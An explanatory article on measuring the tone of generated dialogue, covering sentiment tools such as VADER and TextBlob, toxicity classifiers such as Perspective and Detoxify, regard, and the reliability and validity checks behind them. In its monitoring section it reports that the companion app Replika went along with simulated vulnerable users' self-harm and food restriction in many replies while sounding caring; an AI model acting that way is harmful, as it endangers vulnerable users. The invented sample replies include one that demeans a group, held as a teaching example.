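# Measuring the tone of generated dialogue: toxicity, empathy, moral values, connotation and subjectivity

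## What it means to measure tone, and how a measure is checked

Generated dialogue is conversation in which a language model writes one or more of the speakers' turns. Examples include a customer asking a support bot about a refund, a person confiding in a companion app, and two simulated characters talking with no human present. Researchers who study it often care about its tone (whether a reply is hostile, warm, preachy or flat) as well as its content. Nobody can read a million conversations, so software does most of the scoring.

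The most familiar score is sentiment, which is how positive or negative the wording is. Toxicity is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Expressed empathy is the concern, understanding or interest that the words show for another person's experience, regardless of what the writer feels. Some researchers also look for moral foundations, a set of concerns from psychology that includes care, fairness and loyalty. Others study connotation frames (what a verb implies about who has power, who acts and who gets hurt) or subjectivity, the degree to which a text expresses opinions and feelings rather than checkable facts. People who use several of these scores usually argue that sentiment alone misses too much. Their argument depends on whether each tool measures the property it is named after, which can be checked with established methods.

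### Why people score tone

Comparing chatbots is one common reason. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five platforms and ran two toxicity detectors over them. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 6.4% of Claude's turns and 3.7% of Grok's. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. So the answer to "which of these two is more toxic?" flips with the choice of detector. (The Claude sample was small, at 946 conversations, which makes its rates shakier than the others.)

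Tone can also differ between groups of users. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four language models 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences and varied the age, gender and culture of the supposed user, for 315 personas. When the prompt named only one attribute, all four models had their lowest empathy scores for users from a Confucian culture. For voice assistants, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, include even-handed tone in their definition of fairness. They synthesised each prompt in 48 vocal variants, with different accents, genders and emotions, and checked whether the tone and toxicity of the answers changed with the voice. A model's tone can also be slanted with every user. Bodara, Mushfiq and Siddiqui (2025), in *Bias Beneath the Tone*, describe assistants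 that sound overly polite, cheerful or cautious when the situation calls for neutrality.

Tone measures are also used for monitoring, mostly of companions and support bots. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used a language model to play nine vulnerable users, including people with depression and eating disorders, in conversation with the companion app Replika. An emotion classifier found mostly curiosity (39.8%) and caring (20.7%) in Replika's 1,674 replies. Yet 15.2% of the replies were harmful, often because Replika went along with self-harm or food restriction. A monitor that checked only for a caring tone would have passed many of them. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) evaluates emotional-support bots more broadly. One model plays the help-seeker, and another scores the whole transcript on 19 metrics, from crisis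 handling to cultural adaptation.

### A sample exchange

An invented example helps show how these notions differ. A person writes to a chatbot: "I reported my sister's boss for stealing. Now she won't speak to me." Here are five possible replies.

| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| A | "I'm so sorry. That sounds lonely, and it hurts to lose her over this." |
| B | "You betrayed your sister. Family comes first." |
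| C | "Many companies have a hotline for reporting theft." |
| D | "People from your background find rules hard, but you did wonderfully!" |
| E | "Damn right you reported him. That was bloody brave." |

Reply A is kind, but most of its emotional words are gloomy. Reply B condemns the person without swearing. Reply C only gives information. Reply D is cheerful, but it insults a whole group of people while giving a compliment. Reply E swears in order to praise. All labels on these replies, here and below, follow from the definitions of the properties and not from a tool's output.

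### Three kinds of tool

A lexicon is a list of words with fixed scores. A program looks up each word of a text and adds or averages the scores. In the emotion lexicon that Malik and colleagues used, "angry" has scores of 0.824 for anger and 0.469 for disgust, while "ashamed" has 0.719 for sadness and nothing for anger. The method takes little computing, and anyone can trace a score back to the words behind it. But a plain word list doesn't capture who is saying what about whom. A list of swear words would match twice in Reply E and not at all in Reply B.

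A trained classifier is a model that learns from human-labelled examples how to label or score new text. Detoxify's developers built it by training BERT, an earlier language model, on data from public competitions in detecting toxic comments. Google's Perspective API, long the standard toxicity tool, is another trained classifier, but it closes at the end of 2026 (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). A classifier can detect combinations of words that no word list contains, but it also reflects the opinions of the people who labelled its examples and the norms of the websites the examples came from.

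An LLM judge is a general language model that a researcher prompts to rate text. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) includes such a prompt, written for Google's Gemini 3, which must give each reply of a companion chatbot exactly one code, such as "emotional validation" or "boundary / pushback / referral". Any reply that suggests emergency services, a crisis line, a hotline or outside professionals must get the boundary code, whatever else it contains. Much of the appeal of this method is that the researcher defines the property in ordinary English and can revise the definition quickly. However, the ratings then depend heavily on the exact wording. Read literally, the rule about hotlines might catch Reply C, whose hotline has nothing to do with a crisis.

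In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human ratings.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Many tools return a number, often between 0 and 1. To count toxic replies, a researcher has to pick a threshold above which a reply counts as toxic. Yan and colleagues used 0.1 for Detoxify, following earlier work. A lower threshold catches more toxic replies but also flags more harmless ones, so the measured toxicity rate depends on the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues point out that classifier scores generally do not correspond to severity, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a nastier reply.

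To find out how often a tool is right, researchers compare it with human labels, the ratings that people give to the same texts. Plain accuracy is a poor summary when toxicity is rare: if 7% of messages are toxic, a tool that never flags anything is right 93% of the time. Two other figures do better. Precision is the share of flagged texts that people also labelled toxic. Recall is the share of the texts people labelled toxic that the tool managed to flag. F1 combines them:

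F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot earn a good F1 by doing well on only one.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, supply a stark example. They labelled real messages that users had sent to a chatbot and tested existing detectors on them. Perspective, at its recommended threshold of 0.7, had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7%. It was nearly always right when it flagged a message, and it missed about 97 toxic messages in every 100. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, had the opposite trouble. It caught 77.3% of the toxic messages, but with a precision of 6.3%, or roughly fifteen false alarms for each correct hit. The F1 scores were 5.3% and 11.6%. Both are terrible, and F1 alone would never reveal that the two tools fail in opposite directions. (These are 2023 results on what users typed,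 so they do not show how the tools fare on text that a model wrote.)

### When the human raters disagree

Human labels are not a fixed truth, because people disagree. The obvious measure of disagreement, the percentage of cases on which two raters match, flatters them badly when most cases are easy. Suppose two people judge 100 chatbot replies:

| | Rater 2: toxic | Rater 2: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
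| Rater 1: toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 1: not toxic | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 replies, for a raw agreement of 0.90. But each rater calls 10% of the replies toxic. If both had handed out their labels at random at that rate, they would both have said "toxic" with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and both "not toxic" with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance alone gives 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

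kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 0.44 indicates much weaker agreement than 90% suggests. It also fits the results on the replies that matter, since the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them found toxic. If a researcher took Rater 1's labels as the truth and scored Rater 2 against them, Rater 2 would get a precision, recall and F1 of 0.50. It would be odd to expect much more from software checked against the same labels.

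Real studies show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. Lin and colleagues' labellers agreed on 96.11% of a trial set in which 7.22% of messages were toxic. Two people labelling messages toxic at random at that rate would agree on about 87%. Treated as agreement between two raters, 96.11% gives a kappa of about 0.71, which is good but not near-perfect. In one part of their study, Yan and colleagues had three people check whether a model had correctly identified what users wanted. All three agreed in 85.83% of cases, but kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. Yan and colleagues reasonably attribute the low values to skew, since nearly every case was labelled "correct". A low kappa on lopsided data can mean that the raters were careless or that there were too few hard cases to judge them by.

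Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to any number of raters, and to scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked people to rate machine-written sentences from 1 to 7, with 10 raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. People agree much more about what sounds positive than about what is toxic, so human ratings provide a less clear standard for a toxicity tool to match.

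### Reliability

A reliable measure gives similar scores to similar inputs. Reliability includes agreement between raters and stability over time. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of poor stability, in which a statistical model of teaching quality scored a New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teacher had over 26 years of experience, so their teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

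A consistent measure can still be wrong. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, separate random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic ones, which make it wrong in the same direction every time. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. Small slips with a ruler average out over many measurements, but errors in the heights people report on dating sites do not, because people exaggerate, and men exaggerate more than women. A lexicon is perfectly reliable in that it always gives the same text the same score, but that score can be wrong every time. An LLM judge may give different scores on two runs of the same prompt and may also have systematic errors.

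### Validity

Validity, which is harder to check, is whether the score means what the researcher takes it to mean. Specialists call the defined property a construct, to distinguish it from the tool that measures it. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, based on several kinds of evidence. Four of these matter most for tone.

The most basic requirement, called content validity, is that the tool measures all of the stated construct and nothing else. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the example of text that demeans social groups. A researcher might count comparisons with animals or diseases but forget slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Reply D is demeaning in this last way, through praise, and a checklist of insults would miss it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports a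 test of an existing warmth score on a few hand-written replies, from neutral ones to increasingly long empathetic ones. Every score fell between 0.09 and 0.19. A few examples can't settle whether the score is valid, but they raise doubts because it barely changed even when the warmth was obvious.

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. In practice the other measures are nearly always human ratings, and Chehbouni and colleagues object that many of those have not been properly validated either. Definitions vary from study to study, and instructions are often vague. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, one of them deliberately unempathetic. Some participants rated the unempathetic version as the most empathetic, but a language model that scored the 237 conversations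 rated it clearly lower. Those participants may have been wrong, or they may have been rating how well the coach suited them. Either way, a tool that matched their ratings would have been a worse measure of expressed empathy. Agreement between two tools can also mislead if both have the same flaw, and two classifiers trained on the same comments will tend to make the same mistakes.

A measure should also be distinct from measures of other things, a property called discriminant validity. To check this, Wallach and colleagues would compare a score for demeaning text with scores for hostility and negative sentiment on the same outputs. Some correlation is expected, but if it is almost perfect, the score for demeaning text is probably just measuring negativity. Researchers often present such comparisons as a table of correlations between measures. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) applies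 the principle strictly and treats toxicity, sentiment and regard as separate quantities. Regard is how favourably a text presents a person or group. It can differ from sentiment, as in Reply D, where the sentiment is positive but the regard is low. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges also fail to keep criteria separate, even ones as different as fluency and relevance.

The last check is predictive validity, which is whether a score predicts other outcomes that the construct should influence. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots of the time. Outside annotators rated the conversations in detail, and the authors tested which ratings predicted how good the students had found the chat. Ratings of emotional understanding were among the useful predictors. They also tested whether each rating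 added information to the others. Labels for specific behaviours in single turns, such as showing empathy or contradicting oneself, mostly did. Ratings of whole dialogues overlapped heavily, so eight such ratings of a conversation may contain far less information than eight independent ones would.

This evidence may not hold for a new kind of text. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers must check validity again in each new context. Lin and colleagues trained the same type of model on different datasets and tested it on chatbot users' messages. It reached an F1 of 28.4% when trained on the Jigsaw collection of online comments and 72.1% when trained on other chatbot messages. This loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text is called domain shift. It matters for nearly every tool now applied to generated dialogue, because most of the older ones were developed on social media posts, reviews and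 news comments.

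## Sentiment: what a positive-to-negative score captures and misses

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text's wording is. Tools report it as a number, often from −1 to 1, or as a label (positive, neutral or negative). In everyday speech, "sentiment" also covers how someone feels and what they think of something, so it is easy to confuse with three related ideas.

Emotion is the particular feeling a text expresses. Anger and sadness are both negative, and a sentiment score cannot tell them apart. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, collected 527 million Reddit posts about social groups. Posts about race and posts about disability had almost the same average sentiment. But anger was the main emotion in 26.6% of the race posts, while the disability posts had unusually high rates of sadness (14.2%) and fear (3.9%). (The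 emotion classifiers often disagreed with each other, so these percentages are rough.)

Stance is whether a text is for or against something. *Sentiment Analysis* (Sprugnoli, 2024) gives the example "I think romantic books all have the same plot", which expresses a negative opinion without using negative words. Angry language can also express support, as in "It's a disgrace that they still haven't banned this", which supports a ban.

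Regard, or how favourably a text presents someone, can differ between the people and groups in a single reply. The five sample replies to the person who reported their sister's boss show how far these notions can separate:

| Reply | Sentiment | Stance on reporting the boss | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ("That sounds lonely...") | mostly negative | none | neutral towards the user |
| B ("You betrayed your sister.") | negative | against | low towards the user |
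| C (the hotline) | neutral | none | neutral |
| D ("People from your background...") | positive | for | high towards the user, low towards the group |
| E ("Damn right...") | positive, despite the swearing | for | high towards the user |

Replies A and B get similar sentiment labels, though A comforts the user and B condemns them. Replies D and E match on sentiment, stance and regard for the user, so only the label for regard for the group shows what is wrong with D. Even Reply A's sentiment label is debatable, because the rating instructions in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) count expressions of support as positive language and negative emotions as negative language. A rater who followed them could reasonably call the reply mixed.

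### How VADER computes a score

VADER is a free sentiment program designed for social media. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) started with more than 9,000 words, slang terms, abbreviations and emoticons, and paid ten people to rate each one out of context, from −4 to +4. They kept the roughly 7,500 items whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters reasonably agreed. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

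Next they read 800 tweets to see what makes the same word sound stronger or weaker. They turned some of what they found into an experiment, in which 30 people rated variations such as "Yay. Another good phone interview" with added capitals or exclamation marks. The average differences became rules in the program. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact numbers:

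- An intensifier such as "very" moves a word's score 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect shrinks a little if other words come in between.
- Capitals move the score 0.733 further from zero, provided the rest of the text is not all in capitals.
- A negation within the three preceding words usually multiplies the score by −0.74.
- The word "but" halves the scores before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
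- Each exclamation mark, up to four, pushes the total 0.292 further in the direction it already points.

The program adds up the adjusted scores to get a sum *s*, then squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

compound = s / √(s² + 15)

One of Hutto and Gilbert's sentences is "The food here is great, but the service is horrible." "Great" contributes 3.1 × 0.5 = 1.55 and "horrible" contributes −2.5 × 1.5 = −3.75. The sum is −2.20, and the compound score is −2.20 / √(4.84 + 15) ≈ −0.49.

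Whether −0.49 counts as negative depends on the cut-off. Hutto and Gilbert called anything above 0.05 positive and anything below −0.05 negative. The vaderSentiment documentation page *About the Scoring* lists 0.5 and −0.5 as the typical values. The restaurant sentence is negative under the first rule and neutral under the second. A study that reports only that it "used VADER" therefore omits the cut-off readers need to interpret its labels.

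The formula also makes the score sensitive to length. A message with one "good" and no other scored words gets 0.44. With two it gets 0.70, and with five it gets 0.93. A long, friendly chatbot reply can therefore score near the maximum just by containing several mildly pleasant words.

Some of the rules give misleading scores. VADER applies the intensifier before the negation, so "not very good" scores −0.39 and "not good" scores −0.34, although most English speakers would find "not very good" milder. The rule for "but" is usually sensible, but it works badly on Reply D, where it halves any weight on the words of the insult and boosts the compliment that follows.

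VADER did very well on the text it was built for. Hutto and Gilbert had 20 people rate about 4,200 tweets and used the average rating as the standard. VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with that average, against 0.888 for individual raters. When they sorted the tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER had an F1 of 0.96, against 0.84 for individual raters. Software could beat individual people at this because the standard was an average opinion, and any one person will sometimes stray from it. These are the developers' own results on short, informal messages, and most chatbot replies are longer and more polite.

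### How TextBlob and Stanza differ

TextBlob is a Python library popular in teaching. Its sentiment score, which it calls polarity, also runs from −1 to 1. Moro, in *Counting Feeling*, traced the score to a list of 2,918 words, which the developers of an earlier library had rated largely by hand. Some entries are odd: "airheaded" has a score of +0.5. (TextBlob also returns a subjectivity score, which is a separate measure.)

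TextBlob differs from VADER mainly in that it averages the scores it finds, so ten uses of "good" score the same as one. It also adjusts scores differently. *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?*, a walkthrough of the code, shows that intensifiers multiply a word's score and a negation multiplies it by −0.5. "Great" scores 0.8, so "not great" scores −0.4. An intensifier after a negation has the opposite of its usual effect, so "not very good" is milder than "not good", as in ordinary English.

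Moro argues that TextBlob makes word order irrelevant, which is a little too strong given its rules for negation, but he gives a good example. "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" both score −0.15. The opening sentence of his own article scored 0.0 because none of its words were on TextBlob's list. A researcher who sees only the score can't distinguish a balanced text from one with no listed words.

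Stanza, a language-processing toolkit, uses a neural network instead of a word list to label each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. According to Stanza's *Sentiment Analysis* documentation, the English model was trained on labelled data that includes the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, and MELD, a collection of television dialogue. Such a network can in principle learn to tell who hates whom, but nobody can trace its labels back to particular words, as they can with VADER or TextBlob.

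### The same posts, three different answers

Hemmatian and colleagues ran all three tools on a sample of 60,551 posts from their Reddit data. Stanza classified 64.0% as negative, VADER 35.1% and TextBlob 20.3%. The choice of tool could therefore determine whether a paper reports that most Reddit discussion of these groups is negative or that only a fifth of it is.

The tools disagree about which posts are more negative than others, as well as about where positive ends and negative begins. When Hemmatian and colleagues adjusted for each tool's general lean, agreement improved only slightly. VADER and TextBlob agreed more with each other than either did with Stanza, which is unsurprising because both look up words.

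Hemmatian and colleagues did not collect new human ratings of sentiment, so their comparison can't show which tool is most accurate. The accuracy figures they gathered from earlier work can't show this either, because the tools were tested on different texts. Stanza scored 70.0% on one benchmark and TextBlob about 75% on another. Averaging the three tools gave a reliability of 0.63, where 1 means perfect consistency. Hemmatian and colleagues note that human raters of social media posts often reach only about 0.6. But VADER and TextBlob share some weaknesses, so the tools' consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than this comparison suggests.

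When a study uses only one tool, the headline percentage is therefore its least trustworthy result. A figure such as "35% of replies were negative" depends partly on how VADER scores text. Comparisons are safer because a tool that scores everything too negatively may still rank two chatbots correctly, but only if its errors affect both equally. If two chatbots are equally warm but one writes replies three times as long, VADER will probably rate the longer replies as more positive, while TextBlob may show no difference. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the analysis with a tool that works differently (perhaps an LLM judge) and by having people label a few hundred replies from the study's own conversations.

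### Regard: when pleasant words present someone badly

Even a perfect sentiment tool would miss some of the bias researchers want to measure. Sheng and colleagues found this in 2019 when they asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences with openings such as "The woman worked as". In one case, GPT-2 wrote that a Black man had worked as "a pimp for 15 years" and that a White man had been a police officer, a judge and a prosecutor. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The sentence contains no emotional words, but most people would think less of XYZ after reading it.

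Sheng and colleagues introduced regard to capture this. Their invented examples include "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", which has positive sentiment but negative regard, and "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", which has negative sentiment but positive regard.

To measure regard, they took 360 sentences from GPT-2 and an older Google model, replaced each mention of a demographic group with "XYZ" to hide the group from raters, and had three people label every sentence for regard and sentiment. Raters judged regard by the impression a sentence would give most people, counting only new information about XYZ's character or conduct. Being fired lowers regard because it suggests wrongdoing, but being murdered by a neighbour does not, and being laid off usually does not. For sentiment, raters had to ignore whether they agreed with the speaker, so "Evolution makes no sense" is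 negative whatever one thinks of evolution. Agreement was slightly higher for regard (kappa 0.67) than for sentiment (0.60), so regard was no harder to apply.

They kept 302 sentences and measured the correlation between VADER's scores and the human labels, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They did this separately for sentences about occupations and sentences about how people saw XYZ ("XYZ was known for...").

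| Comparison | Reputation | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Sentiment and regard were nearly the same when a sentence described someone's reputation, because such sentences are full of adjectives like "kind" or "lazy". They differed more when a sentence described an occupation, where the wording is neutral and the judgment depends on what people think of the job. The study may understate this difference because, for each prompt, Sheng and colleagues chose three sentences that VADER had scored as positive and three as negative. This left out neutral-scoring sentences like the one about the pimp, where VADER fails most obviously.

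Sheng and colleagues then trained a regard classifier by adapting BERT, the same language model that underlies Detoxify. They used 212 of the sentences for training, 60 for tuning and 30 for the final test. The classifier labelled 78% to 79% of test sentences correctly, more than 20 percentage points better than the alternatives, which included using a sentiment tool's output as if it were regard. Each test sentence accounts for over three percentage points of accuracy, so the accuracy figure is very uncertain, though the lead over sentiment tools is large. On a bigger set of GPT-2 sentences, the classifier showed wider gaps than VADER did in how often the model portrayed different groups negatively. The researchers concluded that studies relying on sentiment may underestimate bias.

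Some later work still used sentiment for this purpose. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 agents randomly assigned ages, incomes, ethnicities and other traits, and had pairs of them hold 131 conversations. The average VADER score was 0.73 for one role and 0.71 for the other, and the first agent's sentiment did not differ significantly with its partner's traits. This is modest evidence that GPT-4 did not use more negative language with particular groups. But two uses of "good" are enough to reach 0.70, and an agent could have been condescending to some partners in the cheerful style of Reply D without lowering its score.

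The 2019 classifier would not settle the matter either. It was trained on single third-person sentences about one person, whereas chatbots address the user as "you" and may mention several people in one reply. Reply D praises the user and insults the user's group. A single regard score for the whole reply would hide that difference, so researchers have to specify whose portrayal they are scoring.

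### What sentiment measures well

Despite these limits, sentiment is a reasonable measure of wording. Human raters agreed well on it in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, which gives tools a fairly clear standard to match, and VADER's scores came close to human ratings on tweets. Sentiment is also a decent guide to what people think when they describe a person or product in plainly evaluative words, as in reviews. Its 0.95 correlation with regard scores in sentences about reputation supports this. VADER is also fast, taking a fraction of a second on collections that would take slower methods minutes or hours.

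Sentiment may also track slow changes in large collections of text. Hemmatian and colleagues averaged the scores from their three tools over about 102,000 posts on sexuality and compared the yearly results with Gallup's polling on same-sex marriage. The two series correlated at 0.71 over 17 years. This is weak support, since any two series that both rise over time will be correlated, and the year-to-year changes were essentially uncorrelated (−0.08).

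In generated dialogue, sentiment is best suited to questions about wording, such as whether a support bot's replies became gloomier after an update, or when the user's messages turned negative in a long conversation. It can't show whether the bot responded well to those messages, because a reply like A, which names the user's loneliness, would lower the bot's score.

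## Toxicity: definition, classifiers and their validation

Sentiment scores can't reliably separate a gloomy reply from a hostile one, so researchers concerned with hostility usually measure toxicity as well. Most have taken their definition from Perspective API, a free scoring service that the Google unit Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that many websites used to moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation.

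Perspective's definition covers both the manner of a comment and its effect on readers, and the claim about the effect is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, and evidence that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies than others. Because some people leave when a discussion turns nasty and others stay to argue, whether a comment is toxic in Perspective's sense depends partly on who is reading, but the classifier's only input is the text.

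### What toxicity includes and leaves out

Besides the main toxicity score, Perspective gives scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. An identity attack is a negative or hateful comment about someone because of their identity. Severe toxicity is a stricter version of the main score that is less sensitive to friendly swearing. Jigsaw defined each of these in a sentence but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, never explained how they relate to overall toxicity or whether the list is complete.

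Toxicity is easy to confuse with several related notions. Hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as religion, ethnicity or gender, so "You're an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech. Political incivility means breaking the norms of political debate, which a politician can do in polite language. Profanity is a matter of vocabulary and isn't always toxic, since friends often swear at each other affectionately. Harmful advice can be courteous. When the companion app Replika went along with users' plans to harm themselves or restrict their food, a warm tone would have kept its toxicity score low.

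### How Perspective turns a comment into a number

To build the classifier, Jigsaw gathered online comments, including discussions between Wikipedia editors, and had crowd workers label them. It then trained a model to predict the labels. A later version was trained on 38 million records and covers 18 languages. Anyone with access can send a short text and get a score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second.

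Hartmann and colleagues say that a Perspective score does not correspond to agreement between people, and that Jigsaw scaled it against a collection in which exactly half the texts were toxic. Jigsaw, however, encouraged people to read the score as a level of agreement. A Detoxify user on GitHub quotes Perspective's documentation, which gives "You are an idiot" as a comment that might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would see it as toxic.

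That even split matters because toxic text is rare in most real conversations. Suppose the score is accurate on the balanced collection, so that 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 there are toxic. A score of 0.8 is then four times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. Now suppose that only 1 in 100 chatbot replies is toxic. For a reply that scores 0.8:

odds of being toxic = 4 × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.04

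That is a probability of about 4%, compared with 80% for the same score in the other collection, even though the classifier worked equally well in both.

Perspective and Detoxify scores don't measure severity. A mild but obvious insult can score higher than a veiled threat if the classifier is surer that the insult is toxic. For this reason, *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used an LLM judge instead.

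Developers and researchers also use different thresholds. Coral, which makes commenting software for newsrooms, set its default at 0.8. Lin and colleagues used 0.7 on chatbot users' messages, and Fang and colleagues used 0.5 on messages written by GPT-4. Many papers don't report the threshold they used.

### What researchers found when they checked

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate the models themselves. Most of the others compared Perspective with rival detectors, and 18 were critiques. The papers show that Perspective's users often didn't know what they were measuring.

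Part of the problem comes from the labels. Perspective's public definition requires a toxic comment to be rude *and* likely to drive people away, but the instructions to crowd workers let them label a comment toxic if it was rude *or* likely to drive people away. The model therefore learned a broader property than the public definition describes. Under the looser rule, a labeller who dislikes swearing could mark Reply E in the sample exchange ("Damn right you reported him. That was bloody brave.") as toxic, although hardly anyone would leave a conversation over praise like that.

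Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so "You got what you deserved" gets the same score whether it congratulates someone on a promotion or taunts them after a car crash. This is a bigger problem in dialogue than in most other text, because nearly every turn responds to an earlier one. Adding context does not always help, though. When Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on users' messages together with the chatbot's replies, its F1 for detecting toxic messages was 72.6%, a negligible gain over the 72.1% it achieved with the messages alone.

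Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that the published documentation doesn't mention. In the chatbot conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, the average reply ran to 1,115 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is several thousand characters in English. A study that sent such replies to Perspective whole would have measured the toxicity of only their opening paragraphs. Researchers who knew about the limit could avoid this by splitting long replies.

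Some of Perspective's worst results come from studies that used it to measure something other than toxicity. Gervais, Dye and Chin, whose work Hartmann and colleagues cite, compared its scores for tweets by members of Congress with human labels for political incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Toxicity scores are therefore a poor substitute for a measure of incivility, though this result does not show that Perspective is bad at measuring toxicity. Perspective also did very poorly at finding hate speech in realistic samples of social media posts, although academic classifiers did even worse.

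### Bias by identity, dialect and language

The best-known errors concern identity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, probably because words such as "gay" appeared so often in abusive comments that the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Later studies found that Perspective over-flagged African-American English, content by LGBTQ people and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. It also mistook replies that challenged hate speech for hate speech, and missed a lot of hate speech that relied on hints and background knowledge.

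Errors across languages can be just as large. Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A company comparing its German, Hindi and English chatbots by toxicity score could easily conclude that the German one was rude and the Hindi one polite, even if all three behaved identically.

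The labellers may account for part of the bias. A study on Perspective API's list of research found that raters' identities significantly affected how they labelled comments about identity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that people who have experienced harassment are more likely to call a comment toxic, and that tuning a classifier to the individual reader improves its accuracy by 86% on average. But Jigsaw didn't document who labelled Perspective's training data, so outsiders can measure the classifier's bias against a dialect but can't tell whether the labellers, their instructions or the choice of comments caused it.

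Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective was unusually easy to criticise because Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and tests of its own tool's bias. Nobody has comparable evidence about its closed competitors, so the long list of known faults is not a reason to think that Perspective was worse than they were.

### When the instrument changes

Perspective's score for the same text could also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or announcing every update.

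RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test, contains roughly 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Researchers have a language model continue them and score the continuations, usually with Perspective, which also supplied the toxicity labels for the openings. When a team led by Luiza Pozzobon rescored the same openings with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used set of language model tests.

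Anyone who compared a new model's score with an older published score risked mistaking the effect of Perspective's update for an improvement in safety. The remedy was to score both models' outputs in the same week, which was possible only if the older outputs were still available.

### When one tool filters, trains and grades

Perspective is used to evaluate language models, and Google and DeepMind also report using it to remove toxic text from training data. If researchers then evaluate the trained model with Perspective, they can't detect the filter's mistakes. For example, if the filter removes harmless African-American English, the model will see less of the dialect and probably write it less often, so Perspective will give the model's output lower toxicity scores.

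The same circularity can arise in attempts to make a model less toxic. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested a method called DExperts on GPT-2. It uses two extra models, an "expert" trained on comments that Jigsaw's data marks as non-toxic and an "anti-expert" trained on the toxic ones. Each time GPT-2 chooses a word, the method adjusts the probabilities:

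new probability ∝ GPT-2's probability × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^1.5

If the expert gives a word a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the ratio is 0.25, and 0.25^1.5 is 0.125. The word becomes eight times less likely relative to a word that both models give the same probability.

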